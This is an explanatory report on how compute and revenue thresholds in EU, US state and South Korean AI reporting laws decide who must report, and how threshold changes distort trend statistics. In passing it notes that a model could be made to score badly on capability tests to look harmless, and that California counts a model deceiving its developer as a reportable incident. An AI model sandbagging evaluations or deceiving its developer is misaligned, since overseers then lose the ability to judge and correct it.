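# Compute and revenue thresholds in AI reporting rules and the comparability of trend data

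## What a reporting threshold is and why trend data depend on it

Several laws on advanced AI require developers to report the models they build to a public authority. The requirement applies only to developers or models above a certain size, called the reporting threshold. Most of these laws measure size by the amount of computation used to train a model, and some also use the developer's revenue. The reports are meant for oversight, but their yearly count also serves as a statistic on the growth of AI development, and changing the threshold changes that count.

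Suppose that a regulator collects a report on every new model above some threshold, and that after one year it raises the threshold tenfold to lighten the load. The figures here are invented:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models above the old threshold | 20 | 35 | +75% |
| New models above the new threshold | 4 | 9 | +125% |
| Models reported to the regulator | 20 | 9 | −55% |

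Large models became more common by either measure, but the regulator's count fell by more than half. A reader who sees only the bottom row, without a note that the rule changed, will conclude that development is slowing. Statisticians call the point where such figures stop being comparable a series break.

### Training runs and their size

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During a training run, computers pass large amounts of data through the model and gradually adjust the parameters to improve its results. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations performed in this process. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic.

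A training run's FLOP figure is a total, but it is easily confused with a chip's speed, which engineers state in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at full rated speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. To reach 10^25 FLOP, a common legal threshold, a developer would need about 5,300 of these chips running at that speed for ten weeks. In practice it would need more, because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

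The notation 10^25 stands for a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the number by ten, an increase of one order of magnitude. Powers of ten keep the figures short and suit training compute, which grows by multiplication. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the nonprofit research institute updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. At this pace the largest runs grow tenfold about every 17 months, so a fixed threshold that only the very largest models reach today will by then be about a tenth of the compute used in the largest runs.

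### Why lawmakers filter by size

Nobody can yet measure the risk that worries lawmakers well, so they look for a measurable proxy. Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that training compute is the best available first filter. They start from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors (a lower "loss"). Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more harm in the wrong hands, and more people come to rely on it, so a failure does more damage.

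A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, using the model's planned design and the amount of data, whereas a capability test needs a model to test. Compute is also hard to manipulate, because a firm that cuts it to stay below a threshold ends up with a weaker model. On a capability test, a firm can make a strong model look harmless by having it score badly.

A high enough threshold also leaves out most start-ups and university groups, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, excluding staff and preliminary experiments and assuming a low rental price for chips. EU law similarly places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

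The argument's weakness is that it relies on three imperfect correlations, between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for this reason. They would use it to choose which models to examine more closely, then use the results of that examination to decide which safety measures a developer must take.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the large initial run, and expected that later refinements would not let a model skip several generations. In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of pre-training loss for its models over several years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the figures as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress over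 that period came from post-training and reasoning models. The measure tracks loss, not compute, and differences in how models split up text make the comparison less reliable. Still, it suggests that a data series covering only pre-training could have missed most of what changed in those years.

Training compute also excludes inference, the computation a model uses once it is in service. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute threshold imposes obligations based on inference, though it still accepts the thresholds as a useful pre-screen. Heim and Koessler see it as an advantage of compute that outsiders such as cloud providers could check the figures without seeing the model itself. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions and finds that all of them still rely on what developers report about themselves, so any errors in those reports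 carry over into statistics built on them.

A compute threshold exempts small firms only while compute is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023. If that continued for four years, the $7 million training run would cost about $1.4 million. A revenue threshold exempts small firms whatever they train, but it gives a regulator no information about the model. A well-funded laboratory with no product on sale can fall below the threshold, and a developer can cross it after a good year of sales without changing anything about its training.

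All of these thresholds are likely to change. Heim and Koessler list reasons to move a compute threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they achieve the same capability with less compute. Reasons to raise it include cheaper chips, which bring in more and smaller developers, and any evidence that the models in scope pose little danger. The pressure to raise it is considerable, since the median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission amend the Act's threshold, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews for this purpose. A legislature could instead adopt a frontier-relative threshold, for example one tenth of the compute used in the largest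 training run so far. Such a threshold needs no amendment, but it changes every time somebody trains a larger model.

### Populations and coverage

The target population is the set of models or developers that a statistician wants to describe, such as every model in the world above 10^25 FLOP. The reporting population is the set subject to the reporting requirement. Coverage is the share of the target population that is also in the reporting population. In the example at the start, if the target population is all models above the old threshold, the shift reduces coverage from 100% in the first year to 26% in the second (9 of 35).

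Databases compiled without a legal reporting duty have the same problem, because their inclusion rules determine which models are counted. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) draws on a dataset of "notable" models, which qualify through citations, cost, wide use, state-of-the-art results or historical importance. At the time, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them (48%) counted as notable. Coverage is also uneven, because the largest models usually become public knowledge and smaller ones often do not.

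Coverage can change even when the reporting rules stay the same. For 2023, Epoch AI recorded 70 notable base models but knew the training compute of only 44. Since 2010, the full group has grown by 12% a year and the group with known compute by 18%. Epoch AI considers the effect on its projections small because the two projected counts are close by 2030 (155 and 140 models), while its scenarios differ by far more. That is reasonable for forecasting the number of models, but using 18% instead of 12% would be a large error for anyone estimating the growth rate.

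### Duties, data collection and charts

The word "threshold" can mean the point where legal duties begin, where an authority starts to collect data, or where an analyst starts to include records in a chart.

In the EU, providers of models above 10^25 FLOP must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents, and the same threshold determines which models they must notify the Commission about. A legislature could instead set separate thresholds, requiring a few basic facts on every model above 10^24 FLOP and reserving the more burdensome duties for those above 10^26. It could then raise the threshold for those duties without losing any data.

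Epoch AI uses its labels for charting. Its page on AI models calls a model "large-scale" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, and "frontier" if it ranked among the top 10 by training compute when it came out. The Commission's *General FAQ* uses the same 10^23 figure for a legal purpose, as one sign that a model counts as general-purpose.

Changing the definition behind a chart does little harm to comparability when the microdata (the individual records) are available for every year. Another Epoch AI page defines "frontier" as the top 5 instead of the top 10, and anyone can use the microdata to redraw the whole chart with the definition they prefer. When an authority changes its threshold for data collection, some of the records needed for a comparison don't exist. Raising the threshold ends reporting on models between the old and new thresholds, while lowering it adds smaller models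 for which the authority collected no data in earlier years.

### Who would be misled

Forecasters extend past growth into the future, so a small error in the growth rate becomes a large error in the forecast. In Epoch AI's work, for example, extending the 18% trend gives 162 notable models a year by 2030. But the recorded count has dipped slightly since 2021. If that dip is entirely due to late reporting, the 25% growth of the years before is a better guide, and the forecast nearly doubles to 310. A tenfold rise in a reporting threshold would cause a far deeper dip, and a forecaster who mistook it for a real decline would make a larger error.

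Regulators use the number of reports to plan staffing. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, added 38 people as its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, as the Financial Express reported in *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. To plan for this year's workload, an agency needs to know the size of the reporting population, and raising the threshold does reduce the work. But it would be a mistake to project later workloads from that drop. In the example above, the number of models over the new threshold more than doubled within a year. If it does so again, the regulator will receive 20 reports in the third year, as many as before the change. An agency that had treated the 55% drop as a trend would already have cut staff.

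When legislators raise a reporting threshold, the smallest training runs drop out of the data. The average reported model immediately becomes larger, and a committee could mistake this for a sudden increase in the scale of AI. The committee also loses the information it would need to judge whether raising the threshold was wise, because developers no longer have to report the models affected by the change.

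### Where the published figures come from

The EU does not appear to have an official time series on training runs yet, although notifications from providers could supply the data for one. Article 52 of the AI Act requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criteria for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. It also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, the legal category that the 10^25 threshold helps define. The Commission explains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the AI Office has received information from providers since August 2025. Providers submit the notifications through a confidential Commission platform, and the list did not appear to be on the Commission's public pages in early December 2026. These observations cover only the EU, and what US federal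 and state authorities and South Korea publish may differ.

Even a complete list would not provide a statistic on training runs. It would differ from the set of models above 10^25 FLOP because the article lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and lets the Commission designate other models on other grounds. The article also does not require the list to include training compute, and it protects trade secrets.

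Most published trends come from independent databases instead. Epoch AI maintains one with more than 3,200 models going back to 1950, and the Stanford AI Index and the UK government cite its research. Even within this one source, growth rates depend on which models are counted. Heim and Koessler use Epoch AI's data on notable models since 2010 and report that training compute grows about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's dashboard shows fivefold annual growth, but only for the top five language models since 2020. Both rates can be correct, but over five years the first multiplies compute by about 1,000 and the second by about 3,100.

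An outside database can include only models that have become public, and their compute often has to be estimated. The EU's duty to notify begins while a model is still in development, so the Commission's files may cover training runs that no public dataset contains.

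## Which AI developers must report under current laws

Five laws require AI developers above a certain size to report to a public authority, though two of them take effect only in January 2027. They are the EU's AI Act, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and South Korea's AI Basic Act. All five use training compute, but the EU's main threshold is a tenth of the level in the other four. In December 2026 the rules stood as follows:

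| Law | Measure and level | Unit | What developers report | To whom | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (since August 2025) | Over 10^25 FLOP: presumed systemic risk. Over 10^23 FLOP: a sign that a model is general-purpose | Model | Notification within two weeks; serious incidents | European Commission | Summaries of training content; a list of models with systemic risk, once it appears |
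| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Over 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Model, then firm | Transparency reports; incidents within 15 days; quarterly risk summaries from large firms | Office of Emergency Services | Transparency reports; large firms' safety frameworks |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Model, then firm | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; large firms also register | Department of Financial Services | As in California, plus a list of registered firms |
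| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as California | Model, then firm | As in New York, plus a yearly audit of large firms from 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | As in New York, plus redacted audit reports |
| South Korea AI Basic Act (since January 2026) | 10^26 FLOP and other criteria; separate revenue and user tests for foreign firms | AI system; firm | Results of safety measures | Ministry of Science and ICT | No public list known |

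### The European Union

The EU's two compute levels differ in legal force. The lower one comes from European Commission guidelines, which do not bind the courts. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. This test is only indicative, so a narrow model above the level can fall outside the category and a versatile model below it can fall inside.

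Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model counts as having systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its provider. If the Commission accepts a provider's argument that its model does not belong in this category, the extra duties end when the Commission informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Either way, the Commission already has the provider's notification, so counting notifications would give a closer estimate of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP than counting classified models would.

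The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

Providers of models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP do not have to notify the Commission, but they must keep technical documentation, including the computing resources and energy used, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Providers that release such a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from this documentation requirement, so the AI Office would lack compute figures for many open models even if it requested every file. All providers, including open-source ones, must publish a summary of their training content, so an outsider could in principle count general-purpose models by collecting these summaries.

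Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 into compliance. Many records on these older models may therefore arrive in 2027, and counting models by the date their records arrived would then overstate how many were released that year.

### California, New York and Illinois

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted law, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any line of business counts, but a firm that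 has not trained or started to train a frontier model has no duties under the law, however high its revenue.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must include the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, but not the training compute. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, but the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

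Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the Office a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The incident reports and quarterly summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

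New York's legislature revised its law to follow California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions almost word for word. It covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state and exempts academic research by accredited New York colleges and universities. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

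New York's most important addition for statistics is registration. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the act's section on registration, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. They must name their main owners and contact persons, pay a share of the supervisor's costs and renew the statement at least every two years. The supervising office must publish a list of the firms that have filed. California requires no such statement. New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Firms must register by January 1, 2027. Quarterly risk summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

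Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The bill became *Public Act 104-0538* (Illinois General Assembly). An earlier engrossed version, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), sets the same thresholds as California and New York. It requires disclosure statements from January 2027 and audits from January 2028. Firms renew their statements every year, twice as often as in New York, and the state publishes a list of the firms that have filed. Firms must also publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make them easier to compile.

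In all three states, only large frontier developers face civil penalties for failing to publish or report. Smaller developers have the same duty to publish transparency reports but do not face these penalties, so any count of reports is likely to be less complete for them.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on January 22, 2026. English-language summaries differ on whether compute alone determines which systems are covered. Cooley (2026), a law firm, described the draft decree as covering every system trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists training compute above 10^26 FLOP alongside two other criteria, the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. If a system must meet all three, someone has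 to judge whether it meets the last two, and the law could cover far fewer systems than the compute criterion alone would.

Operators of covered systems may have to report the results of their safety measures to the Ministry of Science and ICT. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that no model in the world yet met the compute standard, though the government expected some to meet it soon. The ministry is deferring most investigations and fines for at least the first year, so the earliest filings may be incomplete.

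The act's revenue and user tests determine which foreign AI companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative. A company must appoint one if its revenue the year before was at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in total or at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) from AI services, or if it averaged at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the year. A company can meet any of these tests without having trained a model, so the number of representatives would be a poor measure of training activity.

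### Counting models and counting firms

The EU's duty to notify applies to each model. In the three US states, a developer first comes under the law because of a model, and the heavier duties then apply to the firm. A firm that trains six very large models in a year would therefore send the Commission six notifications but appear only once on New York's list. If two listed firms merged, the list would get shorter even if the merged company trained as many models as the two had before.

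The revenue test can also add developers to the list without any new training. If a retailer with $10 billion in revenue buys a laboratory with a frontier model and $50 million in revenue, the laboratory becomes a large frontier developer, because the test includes the revenue of affiliates.

California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" a frontier model, and the status does not expire. A company that trained one in 2026 and none afterwards would still be a frontier developer in 2030. The number of frontier developers is therefore cumulative and falls only when firms close or merge. The number of large frontier developers can fall in any year, because that status depends on the previous year's revenue. EU notifications, by contrast, record new models as they cross the threshold.

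Anyone counting models must decide when a changed model is a new one. The state laws require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version, and large developers explain in their safety frameworks how they decide what qualifies. If one company reports every update and another reports only major releases, the number of reports will partly reflect their policies.

Duties attached to firms have a clear advantage for regulators because they can cover what a company does with a model before release, as the quarterly summaries of internal use do. A developer publishes a transparency report only when it releases a model, so a model it keeps for its own staff may never appear in one.

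### Reach, spending and power

Lawmakers could also measure size by reach, the number of people or businesses that use a model. A fault in a widely used model can harm more people, and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions reach for this reason. Annex XIII of the Act lists the number of registered end users among its criteria for designating models. It also presumes a high impact on the market once a provider has made a model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

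Reach, the number of people who use a model, is hard to use as a reporting threshold for training runs because a model has no users before release and nobody yet knows how many it will have. The number also depends on how a user is defined. South Korea averages daily users over three months, while the EU's rules for online platforms count monthly users. When other companies build a model into their own products, the developer may not know how many people use it, and adding up the users of each product counts some people twice. An old model can also cross a user threshold years after its training. A data series based on reach would therefore track the adoption of AI better than its development.

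Research spending is more closely tied to training than revenue is. A draft law by the developer Anthropic would cover firms with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell. The revenue test counts only AI revenue, so a carmaker that trained one large model would not meet it through car sales.

Another proposal, a bill on data centers, sets its threshold at 50 megawatts of electric power. The compute this represents depends on the chips. A site of that size filled with Nvidia H100 chips would hold about 36,000 of them, if each draws 1,400 watts including cooling and networking. If each chip achieves 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, the site could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 80 days. More efficient chips would shorten that time, so a fixed power threshold corresponds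 to more compute each year. The threshold also applies to data centers, whose owners may not train models at all. One data center can serve many developers, and a developer can spread a single training run over several sites.

In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the news outlet Transformer describes three proposals in the US Congress that would add federal rules: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give one federal regulator a record of each release.

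### Four hypothetical developers

A technology company with $20 billion in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and sells it worldwide must notify the European Commission, publish a transparency report, register in New York and Illinois, and send quarterly risk summaries to all three states. It probably has safety duties in South Korea too. The same training run would appear in at least four official systems, so adding counts across jurisdictions would count it several times.

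A laboratory with $5 billion from investors but no revenue could train an equally large model. If no rich company controls the laboratory, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it does not have to register, publish a safety framework or send quarterly summaries. As long as it keeps the model in-house, it does not have to publish a transparency report either, and the states would hear of the model only after a critical incident. EU law requires a notification only if the laboratory intends to put the model on the EU market. One of the largest training runs in the world could therefore be missing from every public record. If the laboratory later starts selling and takes in $600 million in a year, it will appear on the New York and Illinois lists the year after, perhaps long after the training run.

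A university in New York trains a language model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and offers it for download in Europe under an open-source license. Because the model is above the EU's lower compute threshold, the university must publish a summary of its training content and have a copyright policy, but it does not have to notify the Commission. The US and Korean thresholds are more than 300 times the compute used to train this model. Even if the university reached 10^26 FLOP, New York's exemption for academic research would apply, though California's law has no equivalent exemption.

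The last developer takes an open model that another firm trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular purpose) with another 10^24 FLOP, or 0.5% of the original compute. In the EU, the developer would become the provider of a new model only if it used more than a third of the original compute, or about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

The US position on companies that modify other firms' models is less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other firms' models are not frontier developers. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and the National Law Review advises that it needs closer assessment. All three state laws count the original training run together with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation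 model", but the wording does not settle whether a company that fine-tunes another firm's model must count the compute that firm used. If it must, every company that adapts a very large open model could become a frontier developer, and the number of companies required to report could grow enormously without any new large training runs. In South Korea, some companies that modify a model count as AI developers, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

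### Which duties could produce a time series

The most useful figure for tracking trends would be the number of notifications the European Commission receives each year. Each notification covers one model, arrives close to the time of training and is triggered by a fixed threshold. The Commission could publish the total without naming any model or revealing a trade secret. The list of systemic-risk models, once published, would be less useful for tracking trends because rebuttals and designations affect which models are on it.

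Researchers can already count the transparency reports that California requires, because developers must post them online with a release date. They would have to search each company's website, since the law creates no central collection and lets developers include the information in a longer document. The count would cover released models above 10^26 FLOP but not those used only internally.

The New York and Illinois lists will be easier to use. From 2027, anyone who saves a copy of each list every January will have a yearly count of large frontier developers. The lists will probably be short, so one merger could change the total by a large percentage. Because New York has a longer renewal period, a firm whose revenue has fallen below $500 million could also stay on its list for some time.

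California's annual summaries will be of little help in counting models. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since its last report. The Attorney General will report separately, in the same form, on whistleblower disclosures. Neither report has to include how many developers or models the law covers, or how much compute they used.

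If the number of reported incidents doubled over time, readers could not tell whether each developer had more incidents or more developers had come under the law, because the published figures would be anonymous. The New York and Illinois offices must produce similar reports from 2028 and 2029, and New York's will be public, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

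The California and New York figures could also become less comparable. If an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents is created, both states may let developers follow it instead. New York would still require a copy of each report but California would not, so California's count could drop even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

The biggest gap in the US records is that they omit training compute. A transparency report shows that a model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, but not whether it took 1.1 × 10^26 or 5 × 10^27. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, nobody could tell from the old reports how many earlier models exceeded it. The EU is better placed, because providers of models above 10^25 FLOP must document their computing resources and the AI Office can ask for the figures. New York could close part of the gap without a new law, because its supervising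 office decides what a disclosure statement must contain and could ask every large frontier developer for each model's training compute.

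## How training compute and revenue are counted

New York's RAISE Act has kept its compute threshold at 10^26 operations since Governor Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, but its coverage changed three months later because the legislature changed what developers have to count.

The first version covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million. It also covered smaller models made by distillation, which means training them on a larger model's outputs, if that step cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final version has neither provision, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Removing the distillation provision narrowed the law, but removing the cost test widened it. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26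 FLOP, a developer would have had to use about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to spend $100 million, and that amount of compute would have risen every year as chips got cheaper.

The legislature also changed the test for a large developer from $100 million in total compute spending to $500 million in revenue. It had first chosen spending because most AI developers do not yet have significant revenue, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* concludes that the switch narrowed the group of developers with the heavier duties.

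Neither version had taken effect, so the change did not affect any statistics. In the EU, a similar change would not require legislation. The AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations for the "cumulative amount of computation used for training", and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts toward it. The Commission can revise the guidelines while the threshold stays the same.

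### Estimating compute from hardware

Under the guidelines, developers may estimate training compute from the hardware they used or from the design of the model. The hardware-based formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the utilization, which is the share of that peak speed the chips reach.

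The Commission applies this to an unnamed image model with one billion parameters, whose developer disclosed 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. Chip-hours already combine the number of chips with the time, so N × L is 200,000 × 3,600, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. With a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 and an assumed utilization of 50%, the result is:

7.2 × 10^8 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

This puts the model just above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but the result depends on the assumed utilization. Language models typically reach 20% to 60%, according to a study by Erben and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Over that range, the same chip-hours give 4.3 × 10^22 to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the model falls below the threshold if utilization was under 46%.

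A chip's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer who looks up the wrong speed will misestimate its training compute by a factor of about two. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training and keeps the same chips equally busy for the same time roughly doubles its training compute.

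### Estimating compute from the model's design

The second formula uses the number of parameters, P, and the number of training tokens, D (the fragments of words that a language model processes):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

During training, the model first makes a prediction for each token, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. The resulting estimate of six operations per parameter per token suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

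One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Another model has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. This puts it above the 10^23 threshold, although the larger model is below it. The Commission counts repeated data each time it is used. A third developer went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the Commission records as 10 trillion tokens.

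The Commission also used these examples to help set the threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the consultation draft had proposed 10^22 FLOP. The Commission then dropped several models by academic and nonprofit groups from its list of examples as unrepresentative. The remaining eight range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission raised the threshold to 10^23.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so P should include only those. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, counting all of them overstates its compute by a factor of 15. Very long texts add operations that the formula omits, but the effect is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

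### When the two estimates disagree

Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and design-based estimates of training compute for 23 models whose developers had published enough information. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Hardware records include everything the chips did and cannot separate two jobs running on the same chip. They leave out work on other companies' hardware, for example when a developer pays to query a competitor's model. The design-based formula covers only the training phases that someone enters.

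The study recommends that developers report both estimates and that regulators use an average, but its main text specifies the geometric mean and its annex the harmonic mean. The choice can matter near a threshold. If one method gives 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^24, which is below it.

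The Commission did not adopt this proposal. Providers may use any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider with an estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP has no duty to notify, even though the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. A model with an estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. This matters little for the largest models, but it could noticeably affect a yearly count if many models are close to the threshold.

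Providers have to make their first estimate of training compute before the main training run begins, so a notification may contain the planned figure. If the provider abandons the run before it reaches 10^25 FLOP, a count of notifications will still include that model.

### What cumulative compute includes

The EU guidelines use two definitions of training compute. For the 10^23 test, providers count only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 test, they count cumulative compute, which generally includes everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. The same model can therefore have two correct figures, and a researcher who combines records from above and below the 10^25 threshold would be mixing two measures.

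The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has a shorter definition, which requires developers to include the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The bill prescribes no estimation method or margin of error. It counts "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, so training with integer arithmetic clearly counts in California but may not in the EU.

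| Does it count? | European Commission, for the 10^25 test | Erben and colleagues | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | Only if the data depend on the model's current state | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | No, if other developers could reuse them | Not mentioned |
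| Training the large model used in distillation | No | No | Not mentioned |
| Training separate models that score answers | No | No, unless the two models train each other | Not mentioned |
| Merged models | All compute behind the combined parameters | Shared base once, plus each model's further training | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | No | No | Not mentioned |

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts its parameters to favor the successful ones. Producing the attempts can take far more compute than the adjustments. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. Counting only the adjustments would have left out more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues would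 count both. SB 53 includes "computing for" reinforcement learning, which probably covers the attempts too.

Training after the initial run used to take so little compute that it could be ignored. The same study estimates that Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. But DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on this later stage. The study also proposes that developers need not track minor operations in detail if together they make up less than 20% of the total. If a regulator let developers leave these operations out, a model that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could be recorded at 9.7 × 10^24. Such omissions would have mattered little when later training took 1%, but they become a serious problem as that share grows.

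The sharpest disagreement is over whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training data produced by another AI model. Erben and colleagues would exclude this compute if other developers could reuse the data, because it does not directly update the new model's parameters. They acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission followed the recital for private data, and a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

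Generating synthetic data can take a large amount of compute. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^24 FLOP to produce 10 trillion tokens. A provider that kept only the best trillion would have used 80% of the EU's threshold before training on any of them. If it published the data, this compute would no longer count, since the guidelines exclude publicly accessible synthetic data. A provider that buys private synthetic data from another company would also have to count the compute, but may have no way of knowing how much was used.

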